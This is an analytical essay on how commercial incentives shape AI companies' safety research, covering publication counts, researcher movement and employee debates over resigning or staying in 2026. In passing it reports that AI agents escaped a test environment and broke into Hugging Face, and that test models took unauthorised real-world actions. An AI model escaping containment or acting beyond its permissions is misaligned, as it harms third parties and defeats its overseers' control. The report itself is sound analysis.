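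Motivated reasoning has less room where the purpose of the work is plain. A researcher who pretrains larger models can hardly call that safety research. There is also little doubt about the aim of removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model, since this makes the model less capable in that respect. RLHF leaves more room because it makes models both safer and more profitable, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. Researchers who do such work can be paid to advance capabilities and respected for improving safety, without believing anything false about the method. Their reasoning can still be biased if they are more sceptical of evidence that the work speeds up AI development than of evidence that it improves safety. Like the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments, they may not realise how biased they are.

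To make this kind of bias easier to detect, researchers could write down before starting a project which failure it should reduce and how much they expect it to speed up AI development. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Researchers could still use a benchmark with a high correlation, but they would have to show a safety gain that a larger model alone would not have produced.

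## What companies publish, and what happens when researchers join them

If company incentives shape safety research, we would expect companies to publish mostly on methods that also improve their products, and researchers to change what they work on when they join a company. Outsiders can check both predictions against published papers. These are an incomplete record because companies choose which work to release, but computing budgets, such as the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised for alignment, usually stay secret.

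### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on technical ways to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best, mostly by reading titles and abstracts. An earlier version of the count missed some relevant papers because of faulty code, so even the corrected totals may still contain errors.

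| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people find it hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
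| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple cases of deception and try remedies on them | 1 |
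| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm that even a misaligned model could do | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach might benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation or making its products more useful. Human feedback, which includes RLHF, does well on all three. They expected companies to prefer methods like RLHF, which already work, to slower ones such as debate.

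Companies gain much less from research on power-seeking. The danger comes mostly from future systems, so customers have little reason to reward work on it now. Some remedies would also make products less valuable, because an AI agent that manages a supply chain needs the same planning and persistence that would make a power-seeking agent dangerous.

Incentives explain interpretability research less well, although it is the second-largest category. Most customers never notice it, and its commercial benefits are indirect. A company might avoid the research because better tools could lead governments to demand explanations of what models do, or it might pursue the research to prepare for those demands. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason.

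The incentive analysis can explain why companies would do the research and also why they would avoid it, so it is weak evidence that incentives produced these counts. It is more useful as a forecast. Delaney and colleagues did not expect incentives to grow much for three neglected approaches: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A count of papers published since July 2024 could test that forecast.

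### Testing before release and harms in use

A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers more organisations and a wider range of harms. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from Meta, Microsoft, the three companies that Delaney and colleagues had studied, and six American universities. They included research on products already in use as well as on models before release. Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers by title and abstract with help from OpenAI's language models. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

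Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, and left research on bias largely to universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. This is only limited evidence against the idea that commercial incentives crowd out safety, because the percentage depends on what else a company publishes. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 others, and publishes all 10 safety projects but only 40 of the others. Safety makes up 20% of its papers but 10% of its work. Anthropic has said that it generally does not publish capabilities research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of its papers than of its work.

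Strauss and colleagues also searched for words associated with high-risk uses and harms. They found 67 company papers (about 4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (about 6% of the universities'). Each percentage below is their count for a subject divided by the group's total output.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
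| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Some of these differences fit commercial incentives. Factual and coding errors, which make a product worse for the customer, made up twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. Misinformation, which mostly harms other people, made up about a third as large a share of companies' papers as it did of universities'. The gap in medicine has a more innocent explanation, since some of the universities have medical schools.

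Research on persuasion, addiction and flattery is a better test, because a chatbot that flatters its users may keep them longer, so a company would have reason to avoid studying the subject. But companies and universities devoted almost the same small share of their papers to it, even though universities don't have the same incentive to avoid it. Neither group published anything in the sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The numbers are so small that a few papers could change the comparison, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

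University researchers also emphasize testing before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% and were similar for companies and universities. Academics often lack the data to study systems in use, because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish findings from those records.

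### Which research counts as safety

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of present harms on both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. These are very different causes. Someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to study loss of control before bias in hiring. If OpenAI moved a researcher from hiring bias to deceptive models, Delaney and colleagues would count one more safety paper. Strauss and colleagues would count the same total but find less attention to harms in use. Whether the move improved OpenAI's priorities depends on how likely and how serious each harm is, which neither count measures.

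Strauss and colleagues' data also appear to be missing the full version of Ouyang and colleagues' paper on RLHF, which has about 13,000 citations. This omission would make their citation totals for OpenAI too low, but would barely affect the number of papers.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a newer and much larger sample of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. It examines how much research concerns safety, ethics or race, and which words researchers use when they write about harm to people. Because it groups papers by conference rather than employer, it shows changes across the field better than changes in what companies study.

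### Research that companies keep to themselves

Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". After ChatGPT came out, companies began to reconsider what they shared. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications fell across companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have held back papers for competitive reasons, but it had also taken on developing Google's Gemini models and had less time for pure research.

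Companies can have good reasons to keep safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues mention that publication could help attackers, competitors or foreign governments, and that some researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. The four tests suggest how to check the claim that secrecy protects the public. If the claim is true, companies should mostly withhold work on robustness, which could teach attackers how to defeat safeguards, but continue to publish interpretability research, which is relatively safe to share, and release details of a weakness once they have fixed it. Outside specialists could read the withheld work in confidence and judge whether the secrecy was necessary. A company that gave a new reason whenever an old one no longer applied would look as if it had wanted secrecy all along. These checks require a list of unpublished projects, which outsiders do not have.

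### Researchers who leave universities

A count of company papers cannot show whether a company changes its researchers' priorities or hires people who already share its own. Following the same people from a university to a company helps, because their earlier papers show what they worked on before. But the whole field may change in the meantime, so a study also needs a comparison group. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among researchers who join a company and subtracts the change among similar researchers who do not. This removes lasting differences between the groups and trends that affect both equally, but not a change of interest that happens around the time of the move. If researchers join a company because they have grown tired of studying harms, the estimate would wrongly include that change of interest as an effect of the new job.

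Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, applied this method to the number of papers and patents that researchers produce. They linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers, 68% of whom worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. They compared academics who joined industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another university. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so they were probably more alike than people who moved and people who stayed. Akcigit and colleagues also accounted for age and field, and found no sign that the two groups' output had been diverging before the move.

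Three years after joining industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison. They obtained about 530% more patents, although from a low starting point, and earned 63% more. This is fairly strong evidence that working in industry reduces how much people publish, but it doesn't show what they study, since a researcher can patent a safety method or stop publishing while doing more safety research than before.

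*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) also compared researchers before and after they joined industry. It found that their citations rose at first, then declined the longer they stayed. It left the question of whether they changed research topics to later studies. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), the work of people who moved to industry tended to become less novel and less influential. That might be a loss for science, but novelty is a poor measure of safety work, which includes repeating the same tests on each new model.

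Researchers who move to industry are also far from typical. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a model that used data from nearly seven million papers to predict who would move in the following year. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with average citations. Anyone comparing them with ordinary academics could easily mistake a difference in talent or ambition for an effect of the company.

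In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. This comparison depends less on who wants to leave. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. This helps explain who moves but does not isolate how the job then affects them. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people published less after moving to these firms, and estimated that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year as a result.

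Researchers could extend this comparison to see whether authors with accepted papers later leave safety research more often than those with rejected papers. Even then, acceptance might directly affect what authors choose to study, for example by encouraging them to continue with the subject of the accepted paper.

The movement of early-career researchers into AI companies may be slowing. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites the 2026 AI Index, which found that the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs. The rush to AI companies that Jasmine Sun heard about at Berkeley may therefore be unusual.

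### What happened in medicine

Researchers have studied corporate influence for longer in medicine, where companies pay for much of the research on their own products. A sponsor can affect both what a study concludes and which questions scientists study. *The ‘snowball effect’*, an article on alcohol industry funding, cites evidence of both, including a review by Lundh and colleagues on results that support sponsors' interests and one by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that sponsorship can move entire fields towards commercially useful topics.

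Results can favour sponsors even without careless work or fraud. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* notes that sponsored studies are more likely to reach favourable conclusions whatever the quality of their methods, probably in part because sponsors suppress unwelcome studies and choose helpful designs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes one such design. In a 2006 overview, most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug, so they could not show that a rival company's drug was better.

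AI companies face a similar temptation. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because testers who want more business may also be lenient.

Industry funding does not always have a large effect on results. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than others, and research on grains accounted for most of the difference.

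The evidence on research topics is more relevant to AI companies' priorities. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study in which Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of projects sponsored by food companies concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, while 10% concerned highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm health, so the companies could fund more research on causes of disease other than their own products without needing anyone to falsify results. But these figures do not show that any scientist changed subject, because the companies may have funded people who already studied exercise.

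Research on future superintelligence could serve AI companies in the same way if it drew attention away from harms their products cause now. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company that publishes evidence of deceptive models reveals a danger in its own technology, whereas a food company benefits when people blame inactivity for obesity.

Scholars still disagree about how much industry skews academic research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some scholars have found no significant skew, and that much of the evidence on both sides comes from surveys, interviews and case studies. Scientists who are surveyed or interviewed may overlook outside influences on their choice of topic.

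University scientists funded by a company usually still have some freedom to choose their research questions, but an AI company can tell its employees what to work on. Its research priorities can therefore follow its incentives even if none of its researchers rationalises anything.

### Evidence that would show rationalisation

Historians of the tobacco industry can trace how companies influenced research because lawsuits made millions of pages of internal documents public, as *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* explains. AI companies' project proposals, budgets and internal messages could similarly show who changed a research topic and why, which published papers cannot.

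A researcher who studied how chatbots manipulate people might join an AI company and, two years later, be working on making its programming agents more reliable. Her manager may have ordered the change, in which case the records might contain a proposal that the company refused, and she would probably still think manipulation important. Or the company may have offered her plenty of data and computing power for programming and little for manipulation, in which case she would probably return to her old subject if it had the same support. If her last university papers were already about programming, the company may have hired her for that interest.

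If she were rationalising instead, her opinion of the old subject would fall after the company gave her a reason to abandon it, without new evidence that manipulation was rare or harmless. Specialists outside the company who read the same research would not change their minds. Her rationalisation would alter the company's research only if her lower opinion influenced what she did next. If she would have changed topics anyway, it would just make her more comfortable.

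A company could test this by asking new recruits which teams they would be equally willing to join, then assigning them to one of those teams by lottery. Before the lottery and a year after it, independent researchers would ask the recruits to rate the importance of different safety problems and the strength of some unpublished findings. Some findings would be bad news for the company's products, and others of similar quality would be bad news for a rival's. If recruits placed in product teams became more critical of the findings that were bad for their own company than recruits in other teams did, the placement probably biased their judgement.

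The company would then let everyone choose their next project, with the same pay and computing power for every option. If the recruits whose judgement had shifted most also avoided the problems they now rated as less important, this would support the idea that incentives influence research through rationalisation. But those recruits might also have developed skills or friendships that drew them to other projects. To separate these causes, the researchers could show a random half of the recruits how their ratings had changed since they joined, and see whether more of that half returned to the problems they had dropped.

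Such a study would still miss rationalisation among the managers who set budgets. One executive who wrongly decides that a danger is remote can change the work of hundreds of people who disagree. Minutes of budget meetings would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed managers still refusing the same kind of project after their original objection no longer applied.

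## The 2026 resignation of Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Most records of why AI companies choose certain research are private, but in the second half of 2026 employees began to argue publicly about their companies' priorities. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because of the danger of powerful AI. Several colleagues who stayed said he was right about the danger, so their disagreement was about how to respond to it.

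### From the July incidents to the resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that models Anthropic was testing had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the development of tools that a later slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

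akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the blogger Willison. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count by company, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. Measured against staff numbers on LinkedIn, which are only approximate, that was 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

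Signing carried little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. It opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He compared this opening to engineers promising better commutes from a bridge that experts thought might collapse. Thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted more signatories, and more important ones. Because of that vagueness, the signatures also do not show how many of these employees fear extinction.

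Coxon almost certainly announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September, though sources disagree about the day. Nolan, writing on Wednesday 9 September, dated the announcement to Monday. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* and a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times both gave Tuesday. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* says he announced it on the same day that OpenAI presented a mathematical result, which Nolan dates to Tuesday.

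### Coxon's comparison of the two companies

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). An interview he had given the Wall Street Journal probably helped them spread.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reported that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal chats. He thought anyone taking that gamble should first be far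 more certain that no safer path existed. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon's account of OpenAI matches Leo Gao's guess that most of its staff do not take extinction seriously. The letter is also consistent with that guess, since Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign it as OpenAI's. But Anthropic's own chief executive signed it, so the difference in signing rates may exaggerate the difference in belief.

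Worried researchers changing companies could explain much of the contrast, or all of it if enough of them moved. When Coxon changed employers, OpenAI lost a worried researcher and Anthropic gained one, but nobody's beliefs changed. Jan Leike had made the same move in 2024.

Selection may also explain why resignations like Coxon's have been less common at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic tells recruits that it is making a dangerous bet, so people who reject the bet are unlikely to join. Coxon accepted it, then changed his mind within months. He told the New York Times that the change "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern. His account resembles the mounting discomfort that dissonance theory describes, but someone who was just becoming better informed might say the same.

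### What the people who stayed said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, but that he believed it was trying its best.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said companies continue building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Writing in a personal capacity, he said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees were more concerned.

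If Marks is right that senior employees worry more, money does not simply make people play down the danger, because senior employees usually own the most shares and would have the strongest motive to do so. They may worry more because they know more, or because Anthropic's founders started the company out of worry. Money could still affect other beliefs, such as how much safer Anthropic makes the world. Marks was giving his impression, though, and did not publish a count.

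Private messages support what Hubinger and Marks said in public. The Irish Times quotes one Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." A dozen employees at several companies described similar discussions, and six people said some workers were urging executives to pause. Reporters tend to hear from people who want change, so these conversations do not show what the typical employee thought.

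On 29 September Reuters reported on video testimonies collected by Palisade Research, in a story the Jerusalem Post carried as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and said that companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. If so, employees could face pressure, unrelated to their shares, to go along with the race.

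### Why these employees were not in denial

Hubinger and Marks warned a very large audience about the danger of AI, so they did not reduce any dissonance by deciding that AI is safe. If they are reconciling their fears with their jobs, they must be relying on a belief about who is responsible for the danger or about what would happen if they left.

Marks's reference to less responsible rivals could be moral disengagement, which lets people admit a danger while blaming someone else for it. But he also cited commercial pressure, an unflattering explanation and a strange choice for someone trying to excuse his employer. He was explaining why companies continue without saying they are right to.

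Someone making a sincere strategic argument for staying also begins by admitting the danger, then claims it would be greater if the careful people left. Hubinger's estimate cannot settle this because it gives the total risk, not the difference one person or company makes. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if she stays and 15.1% if she leaves. With about eight billion people alive, leaving would add 8 million expected deaths. But if her work speeds up the race, and the chance would be 14.9% without her, staying adds the same number. An effect too small to measure could make either choice seem compelling, which leaves much room for motivated reasoning.

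The strategic argument and moral disengagement can therefore produce the same public statement, but they should lead to different behaviour afterwards. A person who believes the strategic argument has reason to check whether their presence helps, and to support an agreement that would let everyone stop. A person who uses the race to escape blame has less need to do either. Many who stayed signed a letter asking for the means to slow down together, which slightly favours the strategic explanation, though signing required little of them.

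Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signatories, described the conflict unusually plainly. He wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now "kind of" wished it were harder.

### Leaving or staying

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She acknowledged that employees might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. In October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave.

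People who favour leaving argue that a resignation is simple and easy to verify, whereas staying to exert influence is a more complicated promise that outsiders cannot easily check. Someone who stays may also find it easy to count minor successes as proof that staying was right. Coxon's resignation had an effect inside the companies as well as outside, since it led Hubinger and Marks to speak.

People who favour staying reply that a company can replace someone who leaves with someone who worries less. They argue that an employee who stays can refuse harmful work, which forces managers to negotiate or dismiss a respected colleague over a question of conscience. But managers can also quietly move the person to unimportant work. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that shaping the technology's direction had become harder before she left.

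In November the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that employees who stay form unions or looser organisations. US labour law protects "concerted activity", which means joint action over working conditions by two or more employees. A company may not dismiss people just for belonging to such a group or planning demands together. The law would not protect every strike over safety, but the blog argues that researchers hardly need its protection, because companies could not easily replace dozens of them at once.

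The proposal could weaken the replaceability argument. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is hard for people to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one if they don't. Organised employees at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse the same work. If both groups agreed, neither company could justify building the model by saying the other would. Astral Codex Ten concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek might build it anyway, and that the agreement might be on the edge of what is legal. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that a joint slowdown could break competition law, but employees would face less antitrust scrutiny than companies making the same deal.

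Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain had already voted to unionise in May. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that one worker cited an expected agreement with the US defence department as a motive. Google finalised the agreement. The vote gave employees a way to bargain but not, by itself, a say over the company's decisions. Lovely and Astral Codex Ten both warn that researchers' power will shrink if AI takes over their work.

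### The challenge to OpenAI's president

One way to test whether insiders have influence is to compare what they asked for with what they got. In 2026 some OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million and pledged another $25 million.

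At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's links with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Some employees were pleased, but the statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. The head of an affiliated organisation had also described OpenAI in a text message as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave any money.

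Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports candidates who favour tighter rules. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given.

By 1 October Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) credited employees with the reversal, citing internal messages. Employees had warned managers that the donations damaged OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026).

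This is good evidence that employees can influence a decision, although bad publicity may also have moved Brockman. It is much weaker evidence that they can change research priorities, because the donation Brockman gave up was his own money and OpenAI did not have to delay a model or reassign any chips. The group also kept the first $25 million, and it was spending on at least 48 congressional races in late October, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

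The complaints were effective partly because employees might leave for Anthropic. Those who stay may therefore have influence largely because managers believe that others will go. Managers would have little reason to take that threat seriously if nobody ever resigned.

### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had spoken openly about their fears. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

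They had also been effective. Wang coined "pacing", the term the July letter used. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to examine its records. Korbak and Balesni also led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

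KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI and the researchers give different accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

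Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work, and said she could not get the IT department to revoke it.

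Outsiders can't establish which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons, and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. The most likely explanation, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that OpenAI was angry about a leak and dismissed people close to the leak.

The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside specialists. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Balesni had feared it might use the dismissals to abandon outside evaluation altogether, but it admitted four outside organisations in November. This does not show that the dismissals were fair, since a company can punish individuals and still adopt their recommendations.

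Whichever account is true, the dismissals weaken the argument for quietly influencing a company from inside. If OpenAI dismissed the three for their safety work, it removed insiders because they had become influential. If they broke its rules, other employees still need to know where the limits are, since an employee who avoids every disagreement to keep their influence may never use it. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside organisations, and warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

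### What the companies did after the warnings

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals. Their companies acted less consistently in the following months.

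| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Building and selling | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing | Nolan |
| August to early September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training to investigate the incidents | | Nolan |
| 28 August | | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model | Nolan |
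| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and rivals agree | | The Irish Times |
| September | | Anthropic and OpenAI both launch new models | The Jerusalem Post |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it has held back a still more powerful model | | The Jerusalem Post |
| 21 October | | Both companies are still preparing to sell shares to the public | Business Standard |
| Later in the autumn | Anthropic postpones training its next model by at least six weeks | | InfoCom |

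The companies showed real restraint, since holding back a finished model probably costs sales and delaying a training run can let a rival catch up. But OpenAI began a larger training run while it was still dealing with the consequences of the July attack, and both companies launched products in the month their leaders called for a slowdown. The pauses were temporary and mostly followed accidents, so they are better evidence that the companies respond to visible failures than that their long-term priorities have changed.

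Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated the extent to which the race was purely a coordination problem. In his view, a company that thinks its work is very dangerous should simply slow down.

The planned share sales could make this harder. Nolan reported that Anthropic might seek a valuation approaching $2 trillion, while OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. New shareholders would have reason to object to long delays. Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is candid, but it also offers legal protection, since investors who have read it will find it harder to claim they weren't told about the risks.

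### The four tests for leavers and stayers

Some of the reasons for leaving or staying were easier to test than others. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but humanity's survival until 2030 would not disprove this, because he said only that it could happen. Hubinger's estimate has the same weakness. Coxon's claim that his colleagues shared his fear was easier to check, and two of them confirmed it within days. Among those who stayed, the employees who challenged Brockman tested their influence fairly clearly, because they made specific demands and could see which ones succeeded.

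Coxon acted on his beliefs twice, first by moving to the company he thought safer and then by leaving it. The seven donors and the staff who confronted Lehane also acted on theirs. Some employees say they build AI only because rivals are reckless. That reason was partly tested in September, when the leaders of those rivals agreed in principle to slow down. These employees can fairly answer that the agreement is not binding. That answer will be weaker if companies reach an enforceable agreement and the same people find a new reason to continue.

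**Do people without the incentive agree?** Current employees' statements about the danger deserve extra weight because admitting it could hurt the value of their own shares. There is much less agreement about whether to stay. Bengio and Irving reject much of the companies' case, but both run safety organisations that might benefit if researchers left. Astral Codex Ten offered help to both sides and left the question open.

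**Did the reasons change while the conclusion stayed?** Coxon changed both his reasons and his conclusion, and he cited new events that had increased his concern. He described this within days, so he had little time to reshape the memory, although he was also trying to persuade colleagues. The people who stayed at Anthropic still cite less careful rivals, as the company did when it explained its founding, so that reason has not changed. But the company's explanation also assumed that careful researchers at the frontier could make powerful AI safe, and Hubinger now says they have no plan for a superintelligence. An employee can still have good reason to stay and look for a plan, but if years pass without one, its absence will become a reason to stop building.
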